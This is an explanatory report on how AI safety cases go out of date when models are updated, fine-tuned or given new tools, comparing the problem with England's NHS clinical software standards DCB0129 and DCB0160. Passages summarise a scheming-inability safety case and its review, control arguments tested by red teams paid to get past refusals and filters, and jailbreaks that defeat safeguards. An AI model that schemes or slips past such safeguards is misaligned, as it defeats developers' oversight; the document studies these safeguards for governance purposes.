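# Keeping AI safety cases valid as models are updated and redeployed: what health IT shows

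## What is a safety case, and why does it go out of date?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, oil platforms, military aircraft and railways, often because a regulator will not let the system run without one. The regulator sets the goal, and the company has to show that it has met that goal, using whatever methods suit its technology. Under older forms of regulation, a company followed a list of technical rules, and nobody had to think about risks the rules left out.

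*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Accidents did much to spread the practice. Britain began to require safety cases offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compares their use in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Since about 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been working out how to write safety cases for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available at the time.

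A safety case is an argument that one system is safe for one use. If either the system or the use changes, the argument may no longer hold. This is a serious problem for AI models, because developers update them often and customers retrain them, connect them to other software and use them for new tasks. England's National Health Service (NHS) has the same problem with its hospital software, and has written rules for dealing with it.

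### The four parts

Much of the writing on AI safety cases starts from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope.

The objective defines "safe enough". In their worked sketch, the model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Few AI safety cases will be that precise soon. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) settled for "no unacceptable cyber risk" because nobody could reliably measure whether a model met a numerical limit.

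The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that are narrow enough to test. Goemans and colleagues begin with the claim that a model cannot help cyberattackers, and work down to the claim that it scored no better than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks about finding software flaws. Each step from a broader claim to a narrower one needs a reason. In this case, the reason is that the tasks resemble real attacks so closely that a model that fails at the tasks would also fail to help with real attacks. If that is wrong, the test results don't support the broader claim. The narrowest claims are supported directly by evidence, which includes test results, expert judgements, forecasts and records of procedures.

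The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, so it matters most when something changes. Buhl and colleagues want it to describe the system and its deployment context, meaning its users, tasks, permissions, safeguards and surroundings. It should also list the changes the case already allows for and those that require an updated one. Their sketch leaves one margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and another for further training, measured against a tenth of the computing used in the original training. Once the model has used up these margins, the developer must write a new case.

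Published cases have been vaguer. Google DeepMind released one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a three-month review of that case by six outside reviewers. They praised its clear structure, but could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and monitoring, or what should happen when DeepMind updated the model. DeepMind had extended the claim to "immediate successors" within four months, without any measurable condition. The reviewers wrote that even a well-constructed case "degrades silently" unless the developer defines how it will keep the case valid. They worked mainly from public documents and were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything,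 so the gaps may be smaller inside the company.

### Inability arguments and safeguards arguments

*Safety Cases* (2024) lists four types of argument, ordered by how powerful a model each can cover. Developers have so far relied on two of them.

An inability argument holds that the model is not capable of causing the harm in question, even without safeguards. The evidence is mostly tests that the model has failed. This is the simplest argument to make, but it stops being valid once the model can pass those tests, either on its own or with new tools.

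In a safeguards argument, which much of the literature calls a control argument, the developer accepts that the model has a dangerous capability and argues that safeguards keep the risk acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for a chat assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, banning accounts and quickly repairing new loopholes. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, provides the evidence by measuring how many harmful requests it can get answered with a given amount of effort. One of the main claims in the case is that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the deployment lasts, so a developer that doesn't maintain them can no longer rely on the case's conclusion.

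Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to fail as models improved. For biological weapons, this had begun by 2025. Major developers released models with heightened safeguards that year after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the think tank BISI.

### Keeping the case up through a system's life

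Engineers have long held that a safety case should last as long as the system does. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (1999) gives the basic reason. The first version of a case rests on predictions, because nobody has yet run the system, and some of them will eventually prove wrong. An update is therefore almost inevitable even if the system never changes. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects a valid case at every stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning. Its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, also asks that the case accurately represent the plant, people and processes.

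*Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of the research, found that safety standards in various industries recommend a process for updating a safety case after a change but don't give specific guidance on how to do it. Companies still update their cases by hand, which costs money and leads to errors. Even the nuclear industry, after sixty years, has trouble keeping its safety cases in use. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced new guidance meant to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents that operators use.

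Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out most of this. In their view, the AI literature asks whether a model is safe at the moment of release, whereas an engineer would build the case from the first design decisions and maintain it until the system retires. The complaint fits the template by Goemans and colleagues fairly well, since they say they focus on deployment decisions, though they also ask for a written procedure for revising the case. It fits Clymer and colleagues less well on the years after release, because their imagined developer keeps the red team at work throughout the deployment and allows itself a month to correct any rise in risk. It is unclear whether a real developer could keep pace. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points to a basic mismatch between the speed at which AI systems change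 and the rigour that safety documentation requires.

### Four ways a sound case becomes unsound

The system itself may change. With AI models, this often means fine-tuning, in which the developer or a customer trains an existing model further to change its behaviour or skills. It may also mean access to new tools that let the model act, such as a browser, a code runner, email or a database. New tools are easy to overlook because they don't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for safety checks on the whole configuration because memory, tool policies and workflows can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same. A developer that reopens its safety case only when the model gets a new version number will miss such changes.

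People may also start to use an unchanged system differently. Kelly and McDermid describe a buzzer that sounds in a train's cab to warn of danger. The safety argument assumes that the driver will take notice. But if the buzzer sounds more often than it needs to, drivers learn to cancel it by instinct and carry on, and that assumption, which perhaps nobody wrote down, fails. A deliberate decision can also make an assumption false, as when a company runs a reactor beyond the lifetime its designers assumed. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, note that an assumption may be valid in one context and false in another.

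A safety case can also go out of date because the system's surroundings change. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air airliner, regulators added a requirement about that fault, and a safety argument written to the old rules no longer covered everything required. An AI model's surroundings include the other software it works with and the people trying to misuse it, whose methods improve.

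Finally, people may learn something new about the system when nothing else has changed. Operating records may show that a part fails more often than estimated in the safety case. Or somebody may publish a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a chatbot's refusals. The weakness was already there, but the developer can no longer claim in good faith that the safeguards work.

None of these necessarily causes an accident, or even an error message. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, warns that a deployment claim "can lapse without an obvious failure".

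### Missing, out of date, or never sound

An out-of-date case needs a different repair from one that nobody wrote, or one that was wrong from the start.

ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the safety management guidance of Britain's Ministry of Defence, tells the project team to carry out a safety appraisal when equipment is already in service without a safety case. The team reviews the likely hazards from the top down, and also draws on accident and defect records and people's memories. The result becomes the safety case.

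The best-known British example of a safety case that was never sound is the Nimrod's. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked on to a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The air force had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the original manufacturers. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the inquiry, says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40% of the risks in the case "were not closed off or mitigated properly", including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The dangerous layout was decades old, and crews had known of fuel leaks since the 1970s, so the case was already wrong when it was written, and updating it after every modification would not have corrected it.

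It is not always clear whether a safety case went out of date or was wrong from the start. When a discovery overturns one, we can ask whether the people who signed it could have known better at the time. Those who signed the Nimrod's safety case could have, but a developer whose model falls to a jailbreak that nobody had thought of perhaps could not. The doubt is greater for frontier AI, because Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, concede on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute that nobody can yet write "full and correct safety cases" for these systems. Updating a safety case keeps it valid only if its argument was sound to begin with.

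The distinction also affects how to read statistics. Surveying hospitals on whether they hold a safety case will find the missing ones, and comparing safety case dates with software versions will find some of the stale ones. Finding a case like the Nimrod's requires someone to read the argument and inspect the aircraft.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer clears version 1 of a general-purpose model for text chat, and a retailer uses it to answer shoppers on its website. The developer's safety case runs as follows.

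- **Top claim:** Version 1 of the model is safe enough to answer shoppers' questions by text chat on a retailer's website.
- **Claim 1, inability:** The model cannot carry out a fraud or break into a computer system by itself. *Evidence:* version 1 failed tests of both, with text chat and no tools.
- **Claim 2, safeguards:** Refusal training and a filter on the model's output keep the risk from harmful requests acceptable. *Evidence:* a red team's results against version 1.
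- **Claim 3, setting:** A wrong answer does little harm, because shoppers ask about orders and returns and the retailer's staff can put mistakes right. *Evidence:* a trial on the retailer's website.

The retailer then fine-tunes the model on its past conversations with customers. Some months later it gives the model access to an email account and the customer database, so the model can change orders and email people about them. After that, a hospital adopts the assistant to deal with patients and connects it to its own email and patient database.

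Nobody edits the safety case. All three claims may still be true of version 1 in a shop, but the hospital is using a different version in a different setting. It is also unclear who was responsible for noticing the mismatch. The developer may not know about the database, and the hospital may never have seen the safety case.

### Why compare with health IT?

Hospital software raises the same question of responsibility, which the NHS addresses in two written standards. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, the organisations that make a system, and DCB0160 covers deployers, the organisations that put it to use. Each organisation has its own safety case and must revise it after a change, and both standards require a named clinician's approval. Health software is also updated more like AI than a reactor is, with frequent new releases while the hospital goes on treating patients. Researchers have collected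 figures on whether hospitals comply with the standards.

Those figures may partly reflect weaknesses in the hospitals rather than in the standards. Sujan and colleagues judged that safety management in healthcare was less mature than in the older safety-critical industries, and that it still mostly reacted to harm. They worried that people in such a setting would treat safety cases as one more document to produce. An AI developer with more money and more engineers might do better under the same rules.

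## What do England's health IT standards require when software changes?

DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to work out how its product could harm patients and what to do about it. DCB0160 requires a hospital or other deployer to use that assessment to make a second one, which covers the product as its own staff will use it. Each standard has a specification with numbered requirements and separate guidance on how to meet them. The first versions came out in 2009 and the current ones in 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

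The standards cover patient record systems, prescribing systems and similar products, and they deal only with harm to patients. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that they exclude software embedded in a physical device, such as an insulin pump, and medical device software that runs separately from any health IT system. They do cover a drug interaction checker inside a prescribing system.

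### From scope to release

NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, have written their own policies for following DCB0160. One of the fuller ones is the *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2020) from BSMHFT, a mental health trust in Birmingham and Solihull. It includes a flow chart of the whole process, and the process is much the same for a manufacturer.

The organisation first writes a plan that sets the criteria for acceptable risk before anyone scores a hazard. It then defines what the system does, who will use it, for what purpose and in what clinical setting. Every later step depends on this scope, because a hazard that is trivial in an outpatient clinic may be deadly in intensive care.

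Next, people who know the work try, usually in a workshop, to think of everything that could go wrong. At RDaSH, a trust in South Yorkshire and the Humber, the clinical safety officer (CSO) runs the workshop with staff from the clinical services and the IT department. The CSO is the registered clinician who must approve the safety documents. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists several methods the group can use. In functional failure analysis, for example, the group takes each function of the software in turn and considers what would happen to a patient if it failed. The group has to consider misuse as well as faults.

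For each hazard, the organisation estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and combines the two into a risk rating. If the rating is too high under the plan's criteria, the organisation looks for controls, which are measures that reduce the risk, such as redesigning a screen, training staff or changing a procedure. It then estimates the residual risk, which is what remains with those controls in place. If that is still too high and no further controls are practicable, the organisation weighs the residual risk against the benefit to patients. If the risk outweighs the benefit, the organisation reconsiders the whole project.

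A control counts only once somebody has verified it. RDaSH records evidence of "effective implementation" in the hazard log, not just a note that the work is done. For example, a hospital can show that every doctor attended a training session and still not know whether they now avoid the error it covered.

After checking one last time that it has missed no hazards, the organisation writes a clinical safety case report, and a senior manager decides whether to release or deploy the system. That manager accepts the residual risk on the organisation's behalf. Monitoring begins once the system is in use. In BSMHFT's flow chart, an arrow leads from monitoring and maintenance back to whichever earlier step a change has reopened.

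The process produces several records, which staff update at different times. They revise the hazard log whenever they identify a hazard or finish an action. The safety case report describes the system at one defined point in its life and includes a copy of the log from that point. BSMHFT describes the safety case as "intellectual planning" rather than a physical document. A hospital could have an up-to-date hazard log and a report that is three versions old, and someone would have to compare them to see whether the safety argument still held.

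### The hazard log and the risk matrix

BSMHFT prints a template for the log. Its description of existing controls is identical to a passage that the training company Safehand quotes from the NHS implementation guidance, so the template very probably comes from that guidance. Each hazard has one row, with these columns.

| Column | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Number, name, description | Identifies the hazard |
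| Potential clinical impact | What could happen to the patient |
| Possible causes | Technical faults, human errors and so on; a hazard may have several |
| Existing controls | Measures already in place that will stay in place |
| Initial risk | Severity, likelihood and the resulting rating |
| Additional controls | Four columns, for design, testing, training and changes to working procedures |
| Residual risk | Severity, likelihood and rating after the additional controls |
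| Actions | What remains to be done, and who must do it |
| Status | Open, transferred or closed |

The status column connects the two standards. A hazard is open while the manufacturer still has work to do on it, transferred when the manufacturer has finished but the deployer has not, and closed when both have finished. Transfers are common. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written for an NHS standard on referral letters, identified 34 potential hazards and classed nine as issues for whoever put the standard into use.

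No column records the software version, so a reader can match a row to a version only through the frozen copy of the log issued with a particular report. But the template is only an example, and an organisation may add its own columns.

The guidance has a five-by-five matrix for the rating, shown below as it appears in the safety case report for the NHS Standards Directory's *Core Information Standard*.

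| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very high** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **High** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Medium** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Low** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Very low** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and the organisation must lower them. A 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it would outweigh the benefit, and a 1 needs no further action.

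Severity depends partly on how many patients are affected. One death is rated "major" and several are "catastrophic". A severe injury from which the patient should soon recover is "considerable" if it happens to one person and "major" if it happens to more. The likelihood scale has no numbers. "Medium" means "possible", and "low" means the harm could occur but on the great majority of occasions will not. Two competent teams could therefore easily put the same hazard in different likelihood categories. An update could also double the chance of harm without changing a hazard's category.

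Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) describes a less obvious weakness in the log. The company says that the meaning of "existing controls" comes up at every one of the more than 25 courses it runs each year. The guidance defines them as measures currently in place. Read literally, this makes a new control an existing one as soon as it is introduced. In the next version of the log, the control then lowers the initial risk, although common sense suggests it should lower the residual risk. Safehand avoids this by counting as existing only what the clinical environment already provides, such as professional training and normal practice. Other organisations have their own conventions, and what is entered in these columns of the log varies widely.

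This matters more for a product with frequent updates. Suppose an alert added in one version lowers a hazard's rating from 3 to 2. Under Safehand's convention, every later log shows an initial rating of 3, a residual rating of 2 and the alert that accounts for the difference. Under the literal reading, the next log may show 2 for both ratings. A developer who later wants to remove the alert, perhaps because doctors find it annoying, could not tell from those ratings that it reduces the risk.

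### The clauses on change

The seventh chapter of each standard covers the period after release. DCB0129 puts changes under the heading "modification" and DCB0160 puts them under "maintenance", but most of the duties are the same.

| Subject | DCB0129, for manufacturers | DCB0160, for deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 7.1.3: record the configuration released | 7.1.1: assess local customisation as part of deployment |
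| Incidents and concerns | 7.2: test them against the safety case, and act if they undermine it | 7.2: the same |
| Modifications and updates | 7.3: apply the risk management process to every one | 7.3: the same |
| Amount of work | 7.3: in proportion to the change | 7.3: the same |
| New safety case report | 7.3: required when the change alters clinical risk | 7.3: the same |
| Version history | 7.3: keep an audit trail of versions and patches | No such duty |

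Clause 7.3 has no exemption for small changes, and neither standard has a scale of changes from minor to major. A manufacturer that corrects a spelling mistake on a menu must still apply the process, but may need only a few minutes to conclude that the correction affects no hazard. The manufacturer makes that judgement itself, and no outside body has to agree before it releases the new version.

A new report is necessary only if clinical risk changes, and many updates will not need one. But the standards define clinical risk as the combination of severity and likelihood, and either can change while the risk rating stays the same. In the matrix above, for example, a major hazard scores 3 whether its likelihood is medium or low. A team that checks only whether the rating has changed will therefore miss some of the changes that call for a new report.

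Clause 7.2 covers new discoveries about unchanged software. If nurses report that two patients with similar names keep getting mixed up on one screen, the organisation has to work out whether the safety case relied on staff telling the two patients apart, not just close the individual incidents.

Clause 7.3 of DCB0160 does not require hospitals to keep an audit trail of which software version was running where and when. A manufacturer's trail shows what it released and when, but hospitals install updates late, skip some and run different versions at different sites. The manufacturer's trail therefore does not show what was running on a particular ward on the day a patient came to harm. A well-run hospital IT department will have that information anyway.

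Some trusts go further than these clauses require. The *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) of ELFT, a trust in east London, sets up a change control board for each system. The board, which must include the CSO, reviews the system's configuration, hazard log, safety case report and safety events together.

### A changed default in a prescribing system

To see how the clauses work together, suppose a company makes a prescribing system for hospitals. In version 4.1, a doctor who orders tablets has to choose how often the patient will take them. Doctors complain about the extra clicks, so version 4.2 fills in "once daily" and lets them change it.

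This is harmless for most tablets, but patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and the same dose taken every day can kill. The hazard log already lists this as hazard 17, "patient receives a drug too often". In version 4.1 the company rated its severity as major, because one patient could die, and its likelihood as very low, because a doctor would have to choose the wrong frequency and a pharmacist would have to miss it. That gave a risk rating of 2, and the company closed the hazard.

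Clause 7.3 requires the company to apply its process to the new default. The team reopens hazard 17 and adds as a cause that the doctor accepts "once daily" without noticing. People often accept defaults without looking, so the team raises the likelihood to medium. The rating is now 3, which is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. Further reduction is clearly practical here, so the risk is not acceptable as it stands.

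The team decides that the frequency box will stay blank for 23 drugs that patients take weekly or less often. Testers place orders for all 23 in the finished version and confirm that the box is blank. They also find that the fix does not cover drug entries that hospitals add themselves, because the software recognises the 23 drugs by their national codes and those entries have none. If a hospital has created its own entry for methotrexate, the dangerous default will still appear there. The company cannot see those entries, so it lowers the likelihood only to low, leaves the rating at 3 and transfers the remaining action to its customers.

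The manufacturer then has to decide whether to issue a new safety case report. It should, because the likelihood of harm has changed since version 4.1. The hospitals also need to know about the transferred action, and they would expect to find it in the report. Shahidipour says that manufacturers must share the report with deployers and tell them about any controls the deployers have to put in place themselves.

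A hospital that receives version 4.2 and the new report has its own hazard log, since it cannot simply adopt the company's. A real example is Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, which that company gives to hospitals using its software. The hospital reviews the manufacturer's documents and then keeps a local log of local factors and controls, with its own assessment of the residual risk.

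Here, the hospital searches its drug list and finds 140 locally created entries, two of them for methotrexate. It replaces both with the standard entry. The CSO also points out that the pharmacists do not check new orders at weekends, so a control the company relied on is missing two days a week. The hospital therefore requires a second doctor to confirm any weekend order for methotrexate. After checking that staff are following the new rule, it rates the hazard's likelihood as very low and closes the hazard.

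| Stage | Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.1 | Major | Very low | 2 | Closed |
| Version 4.2, before new controls | Major | Medium | 3 | Open |
| Version 4.2, as the company releases it | Major | Low | 3 | Transferred |
| Version 4.2, after the hospital's work | Major | Very low | 2 | Closed |

The final rating is the same as the original, but the safety of the new version depends on a list of 23 drugs, a tidied database and a weekend rule, none of which version 4.1 needed. The example also goes well because everyone is diligent. If the hospital had installed the update without reading the report, nothing in the software would have prevented it, and the company's log would still have listed the hazard as transferred even though nobody had dealt with it.

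### Products built on other companies' software

Most health software contains parts that the manufacturer did not make, which the standards call third-party products. The examples in BSMHFT's glossary are operating systems, library code, database and application servers, and network components. Their makers are unlikely to have assessed them for use in healthcare, and a patch to one can introduce a new risk into health software that relies on it.

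DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to include third-party products in its own assessment. Under BSMHFT's policy, the trust should confirm that the manufacturer has done this and check who is contractually responsible for later updates and patches. If updates and patches come through the supplier, the contract should require the supplier to maintain its safety case report and flag any change in the level of risk.

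The definition is wide enough to include an AI model. If a company sells a tool that drafts discharge letters using another firm's language model, the model is a third-party product, and the company has to assess what happens to patients when the model makes things up or leaves things out. Updates are harder to deal with. A manufacturer can usually test an operating system patch before its customers install it, but an AI firm that runs its model on its own servers may be able to change the model without anyone installing anything. The letters could then change without any new entry in the manufacturer's audit trail, which lists only the versions and patches that the manufacturer has released.

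Clause 7.3 would arguably still apply, since part of the deployed system has changed. But the manufacturer can assess only the changes it knows about, and the standards place no duties on the AI firm, which may not think of itself as a supplier of health IT. In practice, the manufacturer would need a contract that gives it notice of changes or lets it stay on a fixed version of the model.

### When the use changes and the software does not

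In the prescribing example, a software change triggered the process. Suppose that a year later, with version 4.2 still running, the hospital lets nurses use the system to prescribe in its community clinics, where no pharmacist checks orders. The likelihood of hazard 17 might well return to medium, even though nobody has modified or updated the software.

Safehand argues that DCB0160 has a gap here. Clause 7.3 applies to "modifications or updates of the deployed Health IT System", while new hazards also appear when a hospital uses the same system differently. The company lists eight kinds of change that it regularly sees:

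- more users, as when a pilot with 10 people becomes a deployment to 2,000
- new types of user, such as clinicians joining administrators
- a new clinical setting, such as intensive care
- new devices, such as tablets in place of desktop computers
- new local infrastructure, such as a move to Wi-Fi
- new procedures or ways of working
- connections to other systems or sources of data
- new settings or configured content

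It gives no figures on how often such changes cause harm, and it earns its income from clinical safety work. But its reading of the clause is easy to check and partly right.

About half the items on the list could count as modifications. The standards define a health IT system as a product that may be hardware, software or both. Changing the deployed system's settings, connecting it to another system, or moving it to new devices or a new network could reasonably be called modifying it. Clause 7.1.1 already includes local customisation in the assessment at deployment, and RDaSH applies its process to any local customisation or configuration. But no ordinary reading of "modifications or updates" includes changes in the number of users, the types of user, the clinical setting or the hospital's procedures.

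Other parts of DCB0160 do include them. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the directory entry for the standard, says that it applies to organisations responsible for safety in the "deployment, use, maintenance or decommissioning" of IT systems. The standard's full title also includes the word "use". BSMHFT describes the scope as including operational use and misuse, environmental considerations and organisational procedures, so a hospital could not claim that a move to intensive care was outside it.

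A better argument against Safehand is that a safety case holds only for the use and setting it was written for, so a report on general wards doesn't cover intensive care. A hospital that moves the system to intensive care is therefore using it without a safety case, and should repeat the whole process as for a new deployment.

This is persuasive for a sudden, obvious change, such as opening the system to a new department, but less so for a gradual one. A pilot with 10 users may grow to 2,000 over two years, one ward at a time, without ever looking like a new deployment. The growth still affects the risk, because a fault that would have been major in the pilot can be catastrophic when it reaches many patients. For a hazard of low likelihood, that raises the risk rating from 3 to 4, which is unacceptable.

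So DCB0160 requires a hospital to consider its users, setting and procedures when it makes an assessment, but has no clause requiring it to repeat the assessment when they change. The supporting material doesn't add such a requirement. BSMHFT's policy suggests reviewing the risk management plan on occasions such as a new phase in the system's life or a change of resources, but doesn't mention a change of use. Under clause 7.2, the hospital would eventually find the problem, but only after somebody had reported an incident or a concern. RDaSH reviews each risk at least once a year, which limits how long such a change can go unnoticed.

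The omission was avoidable. ISO's *Health informatics* (2008), a technical report on deploying health software, came out a year before the first NHS standards and covers both new systems and "changes to an existing system's environment".

Safehand also points out that somebody has to notice a change before anyone can assess it, and neither standard requires a procedure for this. Some trusts put every alteration to a system or its configuration through a formal process, while in others the safety team has to keep asking colleagues what they are planning and rely on them to mention it. ELFT's change control board is an example of the more formal approach, but such a board can consider only the changes people bring to it. For example, a clinic manager who gives six new nurses access to the prescribing system may not think of that as a change to the system.

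The company proposes two amendments. One would extend clause 7.3 to "any changes to how the system is implemented". The other would require both manufacturers and deployers to have a formal procedure for identifying, communicating and assessing safety-related changes. Both would help, but their wording could be better. "Implemented" suggests installation and set-up, so a hospital could argue that adding users to a system it had already implemented didn't count, and "used" would be safer. The second amendment covers only "safety-related" changes, so the clinic manager would have to recognise the danger before reporting it. Staff would find it easier to follow a short list of changes they must always report, much like Safehand's own eight.

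### How binding are the standards?

NHS England published the two standards under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which originally required health and care bodies to "have regard to" them. A body under such a duty must take the standards into account but may depart from them if it has a good reason. The duty is therefore weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, though NHS documents regularly use that word for the standards, including *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* and the questionnaire that NHS England issued for its review in 2026.

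Parliament has since made two changes to section 250. One, in force from 7 July 2025, replaced the duty to "have regard to" standards with a duty to comply. The other, in force from 5 February 2026, allows the duty to extend to IT providers. Neither change has made the 2018 versions binding. NHS England says that health and care bodies must continue to have regard to the current standards, and that future revisions are likely to use the stronger powers.

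For manufacturers, the second amendment may prove more important than the first. If Parliament had to widen the law to reach IT providers, then the old section 250 did not bind them directly, and the pressure on them to follow DCB0129 came from their customers. Shahidipour notes that NHS buyers routinely check for compliance, and trusts can write it into their contracts. Under NHS guidance, organisations should not adopt digital products that do not meet the standards. BSMHFT's more flexible policy allows the trust to deploy a product that does not comply with DCB0129 if the benefits outweigh the risk to patients and the executive lead authorises it. The trust may then have to produce the missing safety documents itself, without the manufacturer's knowledge of how the software works.

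NHS England opened the review partly because the standards date from a time when suppliers delivered software in one piece, whereas many now release small changes continuously. It also says the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. The public consultation was due to close on 11 September 2026. NHS England's directory still listed the 2018 version of DCB0160 as active that July, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* entry listed DCB0129 as active in August. NHS England plans to publish a response to the consultation that proposes how to revise the standards. New guidance and templates may come quickly, while other changes will need longer work with hospitals and suppliers.

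## What does a clinical safety officer do when a change is proposed?

Whatever an organisation decides about a change, its CSO must approve the documents that record the decision. The two specifications describe the role similarly. The CSO must be an experienced clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. They make sure the organisation follows its risk management process, and approve the risk management plan, each version of the hazard log and each clinical safety case report.

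The specifications assign other duties to "top management", the person or group who directs the organisation. Top management supplies the staff and money and nominates the CSO. The CSO approves the argument that a system is safe enough, but the deployer's top management authorises the deployment and accepts the residual risk.

Official guidance sometimes blurs this division. The NHS service standard, a guide for teams that build digital health services, calls the CSO "accountable for clinical safety", but the specifications give overall accountability to top management. A manager who had read only the service standard might think a change needed only the CSO's signature.

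### One release, from request to signature

Suppose the maker of the prescribing system plans version 4.3 and has promised it to a large hospital by the end of the month. The release adds a module that lets the pharmacy reorder stock. It also changes the search box, which listed matching drugs alphabetically in version 4.2 and now puts the ones the doctor orders most often at the top.

The CSO must decide whether the standards apply to the stock module. The specifications define a health IT system as a product that provides electronic information for health and social care purposes, which would include the module. Later NHS guidance refers to technology used in "real-time or near-real-time direct care", which might exclude it. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues point out in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that the original specification contains no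 such limit. A careful CSO would include the module, because patients can't be given a drug that the ward has run out of.

The search box is in scope, so the CSO next considers whether it changes clinical risk. For most orders it probably lowers the risk, because the drug the doctor wants is at the top of the list. But a thyroid specialist covering the general wards at night might type "carb" to order carbamazepine for a patient with epilepsy. Version 4.2 would have put carbamazepine first, but version 4.3 puts carbimazole first because this doctor prescribes it every day for overactive thyroids. If the doctor clicks on it, the patient misses an epilepsy drug and may have a seizure. Programmers who know how the software sorts the list may not know that specialists cover other wards at night, which is a good reason to give the CSO's job to a clinician.

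The hazard "doctor selects the wrong drug" now has a new cause, so the company needs a new safety case report. If the CSO had concluded that clinical risk was unchanged, the company could have released version 4.3 without a new report for anyone to approve or hospitals to read. A manager who wants a quick release may therefore gain more by influencing the CSO's judgement about risk than by arguing about the final signature.

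Next, the CSO judges whether the evidence is good enough. When PRSB, a body that writes standards for care records, produced a safety case for social care information, its CSO used clinical experience to judge whether the risk management strategies were appropriate and effective. In our example, the company has added a control that shows what each drug treats beside its name. Twelve doctors tried it in the company's office and chose the right drug in all 240 test orders. But they used new accounts with no ordering history, so the software listed the drugs alphabetically and never showed the dangerous sequence. The CSO asks for another test with realistic histories, which would take two weeks and make the company miss its delivery date. Management wants to go ahead, but the CSO withholds approval.

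### Can the CSO stop the release?

The standards give no procedure for settling a dispute between the CSO and management over a release. The company cannot comply with DCB0129 without an approved report, so the CSO can make a release non-compliant by withholding approval. But the standards do not explicitly give the CSO power to stop the release. Management also chose the CSO, and could choose a more agreeable one. Many such disputes probably end in a compromise, such as releasing version 4.3 with the old alphabetical list.

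Some deployers have written their own rules. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2026) has the CSO run the hazard workshop, write the safety case and hazard log, and present the case to a governance group. That group approves or rejects cases with a "mitigated high risk". Without the group, the CSO would both write and approve the case. The CSO also does not have to face a determined manager alone, but does not make the final decision.

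A second group at the trust deals with upgrades. It makes sure that staff review the safety case after "any significant changes in use", a trigger that clause 7.3 of DCB0160 doesn't mention. But before a pilot or deployment, the group only has to check that somebody has "considered / commenced or approved" a safety case. Read literally, this would let a pilot begin while the CSO was still writing the safety case.

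The procedure also gives much more detail for new systems than for new versions. For a new system, the CSO gives at least six weeks' notice of the workshop, has two weeks afterwards to write the documents, and submits them a week before the group meets. This takes about two months. For a new version, the CSO must update the log and the report, but the procedure doesn't specify whether this requires another workshop or presentation. A CSO who repeated the full process for every release of a product updated monthly could not keep up.

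A CSO's professional registration may be their best protection against pressure to sign. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* warns that anyone who signs an incomplete or unfounded safety case could put themselves "at professional risk", and advises CSOs to check that their indemnity covers the work. Management can replace a CSO who refuses to sign, but the replacement will also have a registration to lose. The people who approve releases at AI developers generally have no equivalent registration.

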